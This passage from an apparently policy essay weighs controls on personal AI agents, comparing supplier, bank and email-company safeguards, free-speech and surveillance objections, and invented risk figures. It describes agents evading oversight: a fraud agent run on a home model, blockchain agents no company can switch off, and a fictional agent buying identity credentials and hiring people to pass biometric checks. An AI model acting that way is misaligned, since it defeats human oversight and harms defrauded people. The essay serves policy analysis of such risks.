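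Running the agent at home frees the owner from supervision but limits them to a less capable model, because the largest open-weight models need more memory than most home computers have. A smaller model can still write convincing messages about bicycles. The internet provider can cut the connection, but it sees mostly encrypted traffic and has little reason to inspect it. The buyers now depend on the email company, the marketplace and the bank for protection. All three can act as they could in the first set-up, because the agent still needs accounts to reach its victims and take their money.

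An agent that breaks into other computers needs few such accounts, so these controls would do less to stop it. Agents that run on blockchains, which Hu describes, are another gap because no company can switch them off. Even then, websites can stop listing the agent, and companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) can freeze its money. Few hobbyists build such agents, but the example shows why controls on what an agent does to others last longer than controls on its model. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that when organisations' agents work on the open internet, other people control many of the necessary safeguards.

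### The objections

Free expression is a serious objection to licensing people who write or publish agent software. In 2000 an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, in a case about a professor who needed an export licence to post encryption programs online. A law that required amateurs to get permission before publishing an agent would invite the same challenge. A spending limit is easier to defend because it restricts what the program does with money and leaves the owner free to publish the code. Limits on contacting strangers are harder to justify, since an agent may be writing to voters or journalists on its owner's behalf. Such limits should therefore cap the number of messages, whatever their subject.

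Supplier control can also turn into surveillance. A model company that searches for fraud has to examine private mail, including mail from people who never agreed to its terms. Identity checks carry the same risk of theft as a register of agents, and may not stop the worst offenders. In Hu's fictional future, an agent buys identity credentials on a grey market and hires people to pass biometric checks for it. Companies could reduce the intrusion by checking totals, such as how many strangers an account contacts in a day, and opening messages only after a complaint.

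Small projects have good reason to fear rules that large companies can follow more easily. Under the Chinese notice, phone makers that update an agent online must first write a plan, have experts assess it and ask for comments. If OpenClaw's developers had waited for experts to assess each of their many security fixes, owners would have been exposed for longer. Large companies may also help write the rules. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the 20 founders of a self-regulation pact for agents in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Exempting small and free projects would help, as would putting the duty on banks and email companies, which already have staff for it.

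The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can enforce a rule inside the home. Police can't search several hundred thousand houses for unlicensed software, and courts would rightly refuse to let them. Bans also encourage evasion at work, even though supervision is easier there. Baker Botts expected employees to get around bans on OpenClaw and suggested that companies explain the risks and offer an approved alternative.

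But a rule can reduce harm without binding everyone. Suppose that 300,000 owners each have a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, and that 80% of them use hosted models. If model companies' controls cut the risk for those customers by 30%, they prevent 720 of the 3,000 expected incidents. If one in ten of those customers instead moves to a model at home to avoid the controls, and their risk rises to 2%, the controls still prevent 408 incidents. The controls would increase the total number of incidents only if more than about 23% of those customers left.

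These figures are invented, and they again count every incident equally. The people who leave would include most of those planning fraud, so the remaining incidents could be the worst ones. Strict controls on models could reduce the number of incidents but do little to prevent the most serious. Mild controls would give harmless hobbyists less reason to leave, and limits at the bank would still apply to many of those who left anyway.
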